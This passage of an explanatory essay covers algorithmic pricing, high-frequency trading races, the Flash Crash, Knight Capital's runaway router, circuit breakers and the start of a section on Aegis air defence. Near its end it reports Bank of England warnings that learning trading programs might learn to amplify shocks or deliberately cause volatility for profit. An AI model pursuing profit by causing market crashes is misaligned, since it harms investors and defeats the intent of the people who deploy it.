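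However, Assad and colleagues found that margins in these small markets didn't rise unless all the stations adopted pricing software. If one fast firm could easily dictate terms to a slow one, a single adopter should have been enough to raise them. Perhaps the other stations weren't slow enough, since German law makes petrol prices public and anyone can follow them. Or perhaps the software didn't use the kind of rule Brown and MacKay describe. There is decent evidence that pricing technology can soften competition, but little so far that one firm can dictate prices alone.

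### When both firms are fast

In the model, the first firm's power depends on its speed relative to its rival's. If the rival buys equally fast software, α falls back to 0 and the first firm can no longer dictate terms, because it can't punish a price cut before the rival can respond.

Customers may not benefit, though. Clark and Ershov explain that in German markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting then brings in few customers before the other stations cut their prices too, so stations have less reason to do it. Brown and MacKay also prove that when every firm uses a simple rule that reacts to its rivals' prices, those rules can support prices as high as a cartel's. In this case neither firm dictates terms to the other, and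 both may gain.

Two automated rules can also produce a result that nobody wanted. In 2011, one Amazon bookseller automatically set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach $24 million, roughly where the price ended up.

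A fast firm's advantage can last partly because its slower rival has little to gain from catching up. In the worked example, a coerced rival that only matched the fast firm's speed and returned to ordinary competition would see its profit fall slightly, from 0.76 to 0.75. In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, firms choose how often to update prices, and they settle on different speeds for much the same reason.

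But the slower firm could gain a lot by becoming the faster one, and Brown and MacKay warn that this could set off an arms race. Firms can also buy faster pricing software. One vendor offers a basic program that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. Against a rival that reprices hourly, the premium version gives an α of 0.975, but only until the rival buys it too. Old computer systems and cautious managers may delay that purchase, but they seem a weak basis for a lasting advantage.

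### Why the result doesn't carry over easily to war

The model's result does not depend entirely on its simple set-up. A fast firm facing ten slow rivals could still push prices 18% above the competitive level, far less than the doubling it achieves against one. If the rival cares about the future, the same outcome is possible but no longer the only one. A patient rival might, for instance, accept some punishment in the hope that the fast firm gives up.

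The model relies heavily on both firms being able to gain at a third party's expense. The rival accepts a price of 2.15 because customers pay more, which makes up for its lost sales. Two armies fighting over a town have no such third party, and what one gains the other usually loses, so there may be no terms that the slower side would rather accept than resist.

Automated threats between states can work because war isn't purely zero-sum, since both sides usually want to avoid the worst destruction. But these threats are harder to make believable than a threat to cut prices, because a state that retaliates often harms itself too, while a firm that punishes its rival is choosing its own most profitable price.

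A rival firm can also learn a pricing rule by testing it 20 times at little cost. But armed forces keep many of their rules secret, and a side that discovers one by breaking it may not get a second chance. The pricing model is therefore weak evidence for Hegseth's claim that speed wins in war.

### Platforms that decide who is fast

Large online marketplaces can control how often sellers change their prices and which software they use. Brown and MacKay ask what a platform would do if it could choose α and γ for one of two sellers. They assume the platform maximises the sellers' profits plus consumer surplus, with consumer surplus weighted more heavily the more the platform cares about keeping its customers happy.

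If the platform values consumer surplus at least as much as profit, it allows neither a speed advantage (α) nor commitment (γ). If it gives consumer surplus half as much weight as profit, it sets α at 0.23 and γ at 0.71. If it gives consumer surplus a quarter as much weight, it allows full commitment and sets α slightly above 0.5. A platform that cares only about the sellers' total profit raises α to nearly 0.8 but no further, because full coercion would slightly reduce that total.

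The platform's choice changes if it favours one seller, perhaps because it owns that seller. A platform that cares only about the fast seller's profit gives that seller maximum speed and full commitment. A platform that favours the slow seller still lets the fast seller commit to a rule, but allows it only a little speed.

A platform can thus raise prices by limiting what sellers' pricing rules can do. It doesn't have to write any pricing rules itself, own the sellers' software or ask sellers to cooperate. Setting these limits makes the platform a kind of objective-setter that is easy to overlook if we consider only the competing firms.

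Amazon both runs a marketplace and sells on it. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon could detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours and responded to them automatically. The trial is planned for late March 2027, but Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether it should start then, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

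Competition law may do little against coercive pricing because it mostly targets agreements between firms. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that governments should instead regulate when and how firms set prices. For example, a rule allowing all sellers to change prices only once a day, at the same time, would reduce α to 0. In the worked example, this would bring prices back to 1.00 if the fast firm also lost its commitment, and close to 1.00 otherwise. The rule would also stop sellers from responding quickly to changes in cost or demand.

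Recent US laws mostly don't address coercive pricing rules, which need a rival's price but no personal data. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut, for example, have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices, according to Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026).

Regulators who want to limit speed have to consider which firms they are slowing down. In Melbourne, the regulator took fast information away from one retailer and left it with the other four, and prices rose. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn in a follow-up paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, that removing a single firm from a price-sharing platform may not stop the others from coordinating. Stock exchanges face a similar choice when they write rules that determine which traders can respond first.

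## Who gained from the race for speed in automated trading?

In stock markets, a few fast trading firms took most of the profits from speed. Exchanges earned a good deal by selling speed to these firms, and large investors bore much of the cost. The evidence is unusually detailed because exchange computers record each order's arrival time to within a millionth of a second.

### One race, step by step

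An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of open offers to buy or sell. Each offer, or quote, gives a price and a quantity and stays open until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Many quotes come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a London share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 200 shares at £9.99 or sell 200 at £10.01. Then the price of a US share-index future jumps in Chicago, which implies that the London share is now worth £10.02. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now a stale quote, meaning that its price doesn't yet reflect the news.

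The market maker's program sends a message to cancel its quote. But four other firms' programs have detected the same jump, and each sends an order to buy at £10.01. If one of these orders arrives first, its sender gets 200 shares for a penny less than they are each worth and makes £2 at the market maker's expense, while the other three firms are too late. This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public news by reaching a stale quote before its owner can withdraw it.

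The market maker is at a disadvantage even if all five firms are equally fast. Its message to cancel its quote races against four messages to trade on it, so it cancels in time only one time in five. Commitment made a fast firm stronger in the pricing model, but here a standing quote is a brief commitment that leaves the market maker exposed.

### What the failed orders revealed

Ordinary market data include the order that won a race but not the orders and cancellations that arrived too late, so researchers couldn't tell that a race had happened. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the UK's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain. The records cover 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages about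 the shares of 350 large companies.

The study counted a race when at least two traders went after the same quote, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would have come that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's eight-and-a-half-hour day but accounted for about a fifth of its trading.

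Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and more than 80% of race losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and lost another 18%, so its speed gave it a good chance in each race but little control over the outcome. Four of the six mainly traded against quotes posted by others, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided.

Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the quotes that the winners took. When their own quotes were at stake, they tried to cancel in under 8% of races, while the top six tried in about 35%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the slower firms usually learned a quote was stale only when they heard that someone had taken it.

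The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly one in five because the price didn't move far enough. With about 71,000 races a day, the total was around £130,000 a day on this exchange and about £60 million a year across UK share trading.

To estimate the worldwide total, the researchers assumed that races take the same fraction of trading volume elsewhere as in London. That gives about $5 billion a year, but the result depends heavily on how long a gap still counts as a race:

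| Longest gap that counts as a race | Share of London trading in races | Estimated fall in trading costs without races | Estimated worldwide profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures leave out futures, bonds and currencies, so the full total could be larger, but they are based on only nine weeks in a single market more than a decade ago. They are precise enough to show that the sums run to billions of dollars, but not much more.

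### Faster than whom?

The London records show who won the races but not how much a firm gains by moving up the ranking. The best evidence on that comes from Sweden. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covers trading in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014 by 16 high-frequency trading firms, which trade very rapidly by computer with their own money.

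A firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in trading revenue. Being in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as one outside the top five. A firm's absolute speed made no clear difference to its revenue after controlling for its rank.

The fastest firms reached more of the trading opportunities but didn't earn more per krona traded, so they don't seem to have been better at judging prices.

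Fast firms may earn more because they are also cleverer. To check, Baron and colleagues studied what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and again in 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. Seven firms is a tiny sample, but the result is valuable because the upgrades changed the firms' equipment but, as far as anyone knows, not their trading instructions.

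The leading group also kept its advantage. The fastest reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, but revenue remained just as concentrated in a few firms. New firms entered, but they were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

The cost of keeping up did not use up all the gains either. In the public accounts of five large high-frequency traders, trading profits were between 27% and 65% of trading revenue, though those accounts cover all the firms' activities, not only races.

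### Why the order book creates the race

When people traded face to face, "first come, first served" was a rough rule that nobody could apply to the microsecond. Computers do apply it that precisely, which Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* is a flaw in market design. As long as an exchange trades continuously and handles messages one by one, somebody will profit from public news, however fast everyone becomes. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a slightly shorter cable or faster chip, although the firms as a group gain nothing if they all do.

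Investors pay through the spread. A market maker breaks even when

λ_invest × *s*/2 = (λ_private + λ_public) × *L*.

The left side is what it earns from ordinary investors, who trade λ_invest times in a given period and pay half the spread *s* each time. The right side is what it loses, where λ_private is how often it trades with someone who has private information, λ_public is how often public news sets off a race, and *L* is the average loss each time.

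Suppose a market maker faces 100 ordinary trades, ten trades with better-informed people and two races, and loses an average of 10p on each informed trade or race. It then has to recover 120p from the 100 ordinary trades, so half the spread must be 1.2p. Without the races it would be 1.0p, about 17% less.

In the model, a fast market maker needs the same spread as a slow one. It can sometimes cancel a stale quote before anyone trades on it, but by posting the quote it gives up the chance to trade against another firm's stale quote, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

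Cramton and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the London example, the market maker would nearly always have time to cancel. A rival that was 10 microseconds faster would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, a one in 10,000 chance. If the market maker did fail to cancel, the four buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to about £10.02 and leave none of them a profit.

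Aquilina and colleagues used this theory to estimate what London investors would save. On a £10,000 trade, an investor paid about £3.17 to trade immediately, and about 53p of that covered losses from races, which gives the 17% in the table. This figure is a model estimate, not a measured effect of batch auctions, and it assumes that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving.

### What exchanges earn from speed

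Exchanges write the rules of the order book, so they could end the race themselves. But they also sell trading firms the means of winning it, including fast private feeds of price data and co-location, the right to put a firm's computers next to the exchange's own. Each exchange has some power to set the price because, for example, only Nasdaq can rent out space beside Nasdaq's machines.

An exchange has much less power over ordinary trading fees, because US investors can easily send an order to whichever exchange is cheapest. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that the average fee is $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade, or one cent for 100 shares. They estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from fast data and co-location in 2015. If that revenue grew by 10% a year,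 it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

In their model, a single exchange that switched to batch auctions could offer narrower spreads, attract all the trading and charge a fee for the improvement. But its rivals could copy it. Competition would then drive the fee down to nothing, and the exchanges would also lose their revenue from selling speed. All the exchanges are better off if none of them switches, which may be why, as of 2022, no large established exchange had embraced the idea.

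Exchanges can't keep most of the race profits, though. If one charges too much for speed, fast firms can move their quotes to a competitor, taking much of the trading with them. In the model, three exchange groups dealing with six fast firms can keep at most 30% of the profits.

The London-based estimate implies race profits of about $2.8 billion on the three US groups' exchanges in 2018. Assuming 10% annual growth, the groups' revenue from selling speed would have been around $1 billion that year, a little over a third as much. This comparison is crude, since some customers buy fast data for reasons unrelated to races.

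Budish and colleagues think regulators could get one exchange to adopt batch auctions first without forcing every exchange to change, for example by protecting it from imitators for a while. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more of the blame on regulation, because an exchange has to bear the considerable cost of getting batch auctions approved and its rivals can then take advantage of that approval.

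### Speed bumps

A more modest reform, the speed bump, has made more progress. It is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The best-known is at IEX, a US exchange that sends orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable to delay them by 350 microseconds.

Delaying every message equally wouldn't change who arrives first. IEX's delay works because its software monitors prices on other exchanges and, when they seem to be moving, updates its customers' quotes while incoming orders are still in the coil. In the London example, the exchange would often have corrected the £10.01 offer before any of the four buyers could reach it, so the market maker would no longer have had to be fast.

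IEX first used this technology for shares, and a federal appeals court upheld the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) approval. In September 2025 the SEC also approved an IEX exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader and market maker, asked another appeals court to overturn that decision. The company handles about 30% of US options volume, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026).

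Citadel denied that latency arbitrage exists in options markets. Its lawyer also argued that the speed bump rule was unfair because it "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The speed bump does favour traders who post quotes over those who trade against those quotes, but an ordinary order book isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever has the fastest connection.

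The court rejected all of Citadel's objections on 29 May 2026. Its opinion, partly reproduced in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), puts investors' losses to latency arbitrage at more than $5 billion a year. That figure is close to the London-based estimate but is given without the wide range that should go with it.

The ruling settles whether IEX may use the speed bump for options, but not how much investors will save. The judges asked whether the SEC had enough evidence for its decision, which is a lower bar than measuring the effect on spreads. OCC, which settles US options trades, announced in October 2026 that it would settle trades for IEX's new exchange (OCC, 2026). That is too recent to have produced useful evidence about costs. For now, the case for speed bumps and batch auctions rests much more on theory and on measurements of the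 problem than on results from exchanges that have tried them.

### Did investors gain too?

Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and buying and selling easier. There is decent evidence for part of this. *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* describes a single fast trader that took part in 14.4% of all trades across two competing exchanges. The trader acted mainly as a market maker, and its arrival seems to have been crucial to the success of Chi-X, the newer exchange.

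Speed also helps market makers control their risks. The Swedish study found that the fastest firms were less likely than others to be caught with a stale quote after index futures moved. If a firm can withdraw a quote, or hedge a trade with an offsetting one elsewhere, before prices move against it, it can afford to offer a narrower spread.

However, much of this defends automation in general, and the race for speed is only one part of automation. Trading costs fell a great deal as computers replaced people on trading floors. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and that as recently as about 2010 firms were still measuring the race in thousandths of a second. Gains from the later move to millionths of a second are much harder to find.

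Market makers also need much of their speed to protect themselves from other fast traders. If nobody could snipe a quote within 10 microseconds, they would have little need to cancel one that quickly. Batch auctions would still let programs set prices and manage risk, so investors could keep most of the benefits of automation.

The race costs investors about half a penny per £100 traded, which shouldn't affect how ordinary households save for retirement but matters more to pension funds and other large investors, because they trade huge amounts. Society also loses the use of the cables, microwave links and skilled engineers that firms devote to beating one another by a few microseconds. Critics worry about market stability too, though that worry is as much about faulty programs as about races. On the evidence so far, automated trading has probably been good for investors overall, but the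 race for the last few microseconds has probably cost them more than it gave them.

### Instructions, machines and market rules

The claim that power moves to whoever writes the instructions holds up poorly inside the trading firms. The instruction that wins a race is roughly "if the futures price jumps, buy the shares that haven't moved yet", and every serious competitor knows it. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so obvious that capturing it is mainly a contest of speed. In Stockholm, firms' revenues seem to have changed when their connections changed. This evidence fits the rival view that the owners of fast machinery gain the most.

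The claim holds up better when applied to the rules of the market. A lead of 10 microseconds is valuable on an exchange that handles orders one by one, but almost worthless on one that runs an auction every tenth of a second. An exchange can use either design without building a faster machine or knowing anything about its customers' strategies. Exchanges and their regulators set objectives by imposing limits, much like online marketplaces that can limit how quickly sellers change prices. They were able to impose a limit on Citadel despite its objections in court.

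But these rule-writers didn't collect most of the money, and they weren't entirely free to choose the rules. An exchange risked losing the revenue from selling speed for good if it stopped, and losing customers if it charged too much. The SEC could have imposed batch auctions, but in 2014 its chair, Mary Jo White, said she was wary of prescribing an optimal trading speed and preferred to let exchanges compete. Several bodies therefore share the power to decide whether speed is profitable, and some of them profit from keeping the current rules.

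The fast firms kept their advantage for at least the five years of the Swedish data, although they had to keep getting faster to do so. Their advantage was more over slower traders than over one another, since even the best firm in London lost nearly as many races as it won. It also depended on an exchange rule that the firms didn't control. A firm could spend years becoming 10 microseconds faster than everyone else and then lose nearly all the benefit on any exchange that switched to batch auctions, even if no rival had caught up.

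## What happened when trading programs carried out flawed instructions at speed?

Races for stale quotes cost investors a little at a time, but fast trading programs have also caused large, sudden losses by carrying out bad instructions. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a program followed an instruction that left out something important. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital ran a program by mistake.

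### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling it is a quick way to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the market that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

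The company instructed a program to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The quote is from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

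At first, high-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the E-minis that the program sold. The arbitrageurs also sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange.

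The exchange's computer then stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. CME had set this circuit breaker in advance to keep chains of automatic sell orders from pushing the price more than six points at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with what amounted to a single batch auction.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

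Many individual shares had no such pause, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some buy quotes were placeholders as low as a penny, which market makers had never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The Dow Jones index had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen.

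### How volume fed on itself

The program's instruction treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Usually it is, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, even if hardly anyone wants to keep them. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes how this "hot potato" trading sped up the program.

Suppose that trading unconnected with the program comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute. The program counts all of these trades as volume, so its sales settle at

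0.09 × *B* / (1 − 0.09 × *m*) contracts a minute.

If *B* is 30,000, which is close to the actual average volume that hour, and each contract changes hands once, the program sells about 3,000 a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells about 4,900. If each changes hands more than 11 times, sales keep accelerating until the order runs out. So this loop can make the selling much faster without growing out of control, and it probably did so much damage only because there were too few buyers.

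A minimum price would have stopped the program, but it would also have left the fund company unprotected when prices fell, which was when it most needed protection. A limit on how many contracts the program could sell in an hour might have served the company better.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) rejected the idea that the sell program was to blame, pointing out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and under 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of it went through while prices were rising.

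These figures weaken the case that the program's own sales pushed prices down in the final minutes. But the program could still have been following its rule with a share below 5%, because if volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. CME also had an interest in the answer, since the trades took place on its exchange.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified 16 accounts that traded extremely often while holding few contracts. As prices fell, these accounts traded much as they had on the three previous days, and they appear to have used latency arbitrage throughout.

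The fast traders may still have made the fall worse. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, while long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more than long-term buyers bought during the fall. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. They had no duty to keep buying, and their usual practice of buying a little and quickly selling it again gave little support when the market lacked buyers willing to hold a lot. The joint report drew partly on an early version of this paper, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

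Five years later, US authorities identified another possible cause of the crash. The CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near Heathrow Airport, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program placed four to six very large sell orders and kept repricing them just above what buyers would pay. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

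Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and admitted in the civil case that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

He probably didn't cause the crash. He cancelled his orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Those orders were worth around $200 million, while the sell program actually sold $1.9 billion of contracts on the way down. A separate paper also called *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), studied the trading millisecond by millisecond and blamed market conditions combined with the large sell order. Fortune (2016) reported that they thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing could have caused the crash. His orders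 may still have helped scare off buyers earlier in the afternoon.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed.

The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

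In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code from the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

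Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven, which made them run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. In 37 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

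Knight's limits didn't stop the orders. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. If they built up evenly, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router, so it relied on a person to notice the breach. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and didn't show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell why.

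Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data to set live prices. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders too.

### An incomplete instruction and an unintended program

The fund company's program followed its instruction, but the instruction left out price, which the company presumably cared about. Better testing wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the program could have passed every test of whether it sold 9% of trading volume. Someone would have had to realise beforehand that volume might surge while buyers disappeared.

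Knight's case is different because its current instructions were fine, but the eighth server wasn't running them. Knight could have prevented this without foreseeing the exact error. The SEC noted that it could have compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Even a crude check would have caught a program making thousands of trades for each order.

Both cases support the claim that speed lets advance instructions determine more of what happens, but this didn't give much power to the people who wrote the instructions. Knight owned the fast machinery and wrote all of its code, yet within a year its parent company merged with another trading firm. Some traders on the other side of Knight's orders got unusually good prices, but only because they happened to be in the market that morning.

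### The limits that followed

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, after the Flash Crash and before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers choose the thresholds themselves, and their chief executives must certify the controls each year.

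The rule was therefore already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, after a review that mostly listed existing controls and did not examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was far larger and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their checks. It is hard to judge how well such checks have worked since, because outsiders rarely see the orders they block.

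Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the router when it malfunctioned. A kill switch cuts a program or firm off from the market. A manual switch has the weakness Wiener saw in off switches, since a person must first know that something is wrong. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router stayed connected. An automatic switch avoids this delay. Knight already had one for some strategies in another trading group, where it stopped trading when losses passed a limit.

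Other limits apply to the whole market. In May 2012 the SEC approved price bands, called Limit Up-Limit Down, that prevent trades in a share too far from its recent price, which directly addresses the penny trades of 2010. On the same day it approved new thresholds for market-wide halts, which had existed since 1988 but hadn't stopped trading in the Flash Crash. According to IEX (2020), the consensus afterwards was that halting trading would have been better.

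Under the new rules, if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator write these rules, and the SEC approves them.

### March 2020

The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

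| Date | Time trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group was judging its own members' rules, since it consisted of exchanges and the industry regulator, which write the limits. Its advisers came from trading and investment firms that trade under those limits, including Citadel Securities and Virtu.

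The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, studied detailed trading data and also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Its study found that traders tended to hold back when a halt looked close, although a common worry is that they will rush to sell and so trigger it.

On three of the four days in March 2020 when trading was halted, the market still closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but this is only weak evidence against halts. In the Flash Crash, prices had fallen far below what most investors thought shares were worth, so a pause of a few seconds could bring buyers back. In March 2020, investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A halt could give them time to think and raise money, but it couldn't change the bad news. Without similar days on which trading continued, it is also hard to tell how much the halts contributed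 to the later calm.

The halts revealed some practical problems. On 16 March trading stopped one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had finished their opening auctions. Overnight E-mini trading had also hit a separate 5% limit before three of the four halts. CME has since raised that limit to 7% and now restarts E-mini trading five minutes before shares reopen, so that investors have a price to go by.

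Limits in one market don't protect others, either. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a sudden swing in US government bond prices in October 2014 as a sign that such events may be part of modern markets.

### What central banks say about AI trading

Central banks worry that AI could cause new versions of the Flash Crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms using advanced AI might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. Each firm could manage its own risks well and still contribute to a crash, because it has little reason to consider the effect on the whole market. Fast traders behaved similarly in 2010, without advanced AI.

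AI that learns its own strategy could also make incomplete instructions more dangerous. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, fears that some trading programs could "learn behaviour which actively amplifies shocks", as quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. The committee later said that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

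Anyone who read the sell program's instruction in 2010 could have seen that it ignored price. But a firm that tells a learning program to maximise profit may not find out that the program profits from crashes until the program has helped cause one. About half of the financial firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

These warnings are about what could happen. In April 2025 the Bank thought that fully autonomous trading models were not yet widely used, though it considered them a plausible development. Market-wide halts should still stop such models from trading, because the halts depend only on prices and don't require anyone to understand the models' strategies. But a halt helps mainly by giving buyers time to arrive. If most potential buyers are similar models that are all trying to sell, a 15-minute halt may change little unless people use the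 time to step in.

In July 2026 the Bank warned more broadly that rapid advances in AI had increased the risks from cyber-attacks and high share prices in the AI sector, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). If investors decided that AI companies were worth much less, the fall in share prices would probably look more like March 2020 than the Flash Crash, and trading halts could slow it but not reverse it.

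## What did automated air defence and missile warning show about control?

Armed forces gave computers a role in firing decisions decades ago because they can't pause an incoming missile to let people think, as stock exchanges can by halting trading for 15 minutes. In one of the best-documented failures, people overlooked good data from a computer, and in two others, a computer misidentified what it was tracking.

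### Aegis and rules written in advance

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will hit in 83 seconds. If the crew takes 40 seconds to fire at each missile and deals with them one at a time, it can fire at only two, and a third will get through. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) warned that modern weapons would leave commanders only tens of minutes to make decisions across a huge area of ocean, and that no single person could keep detailed control in those conditions.

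The US Navy's Aegis is a system of radars, computers and missiles that can run with different amounts of human involvement. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. In manual, people carry out each engagement. In Semi-Auto the computer does part of the aiming, and in Auto SM it does more, but in both a person must still act before Aegis fires. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at whatever meets its conditions, unless somebody stops it.

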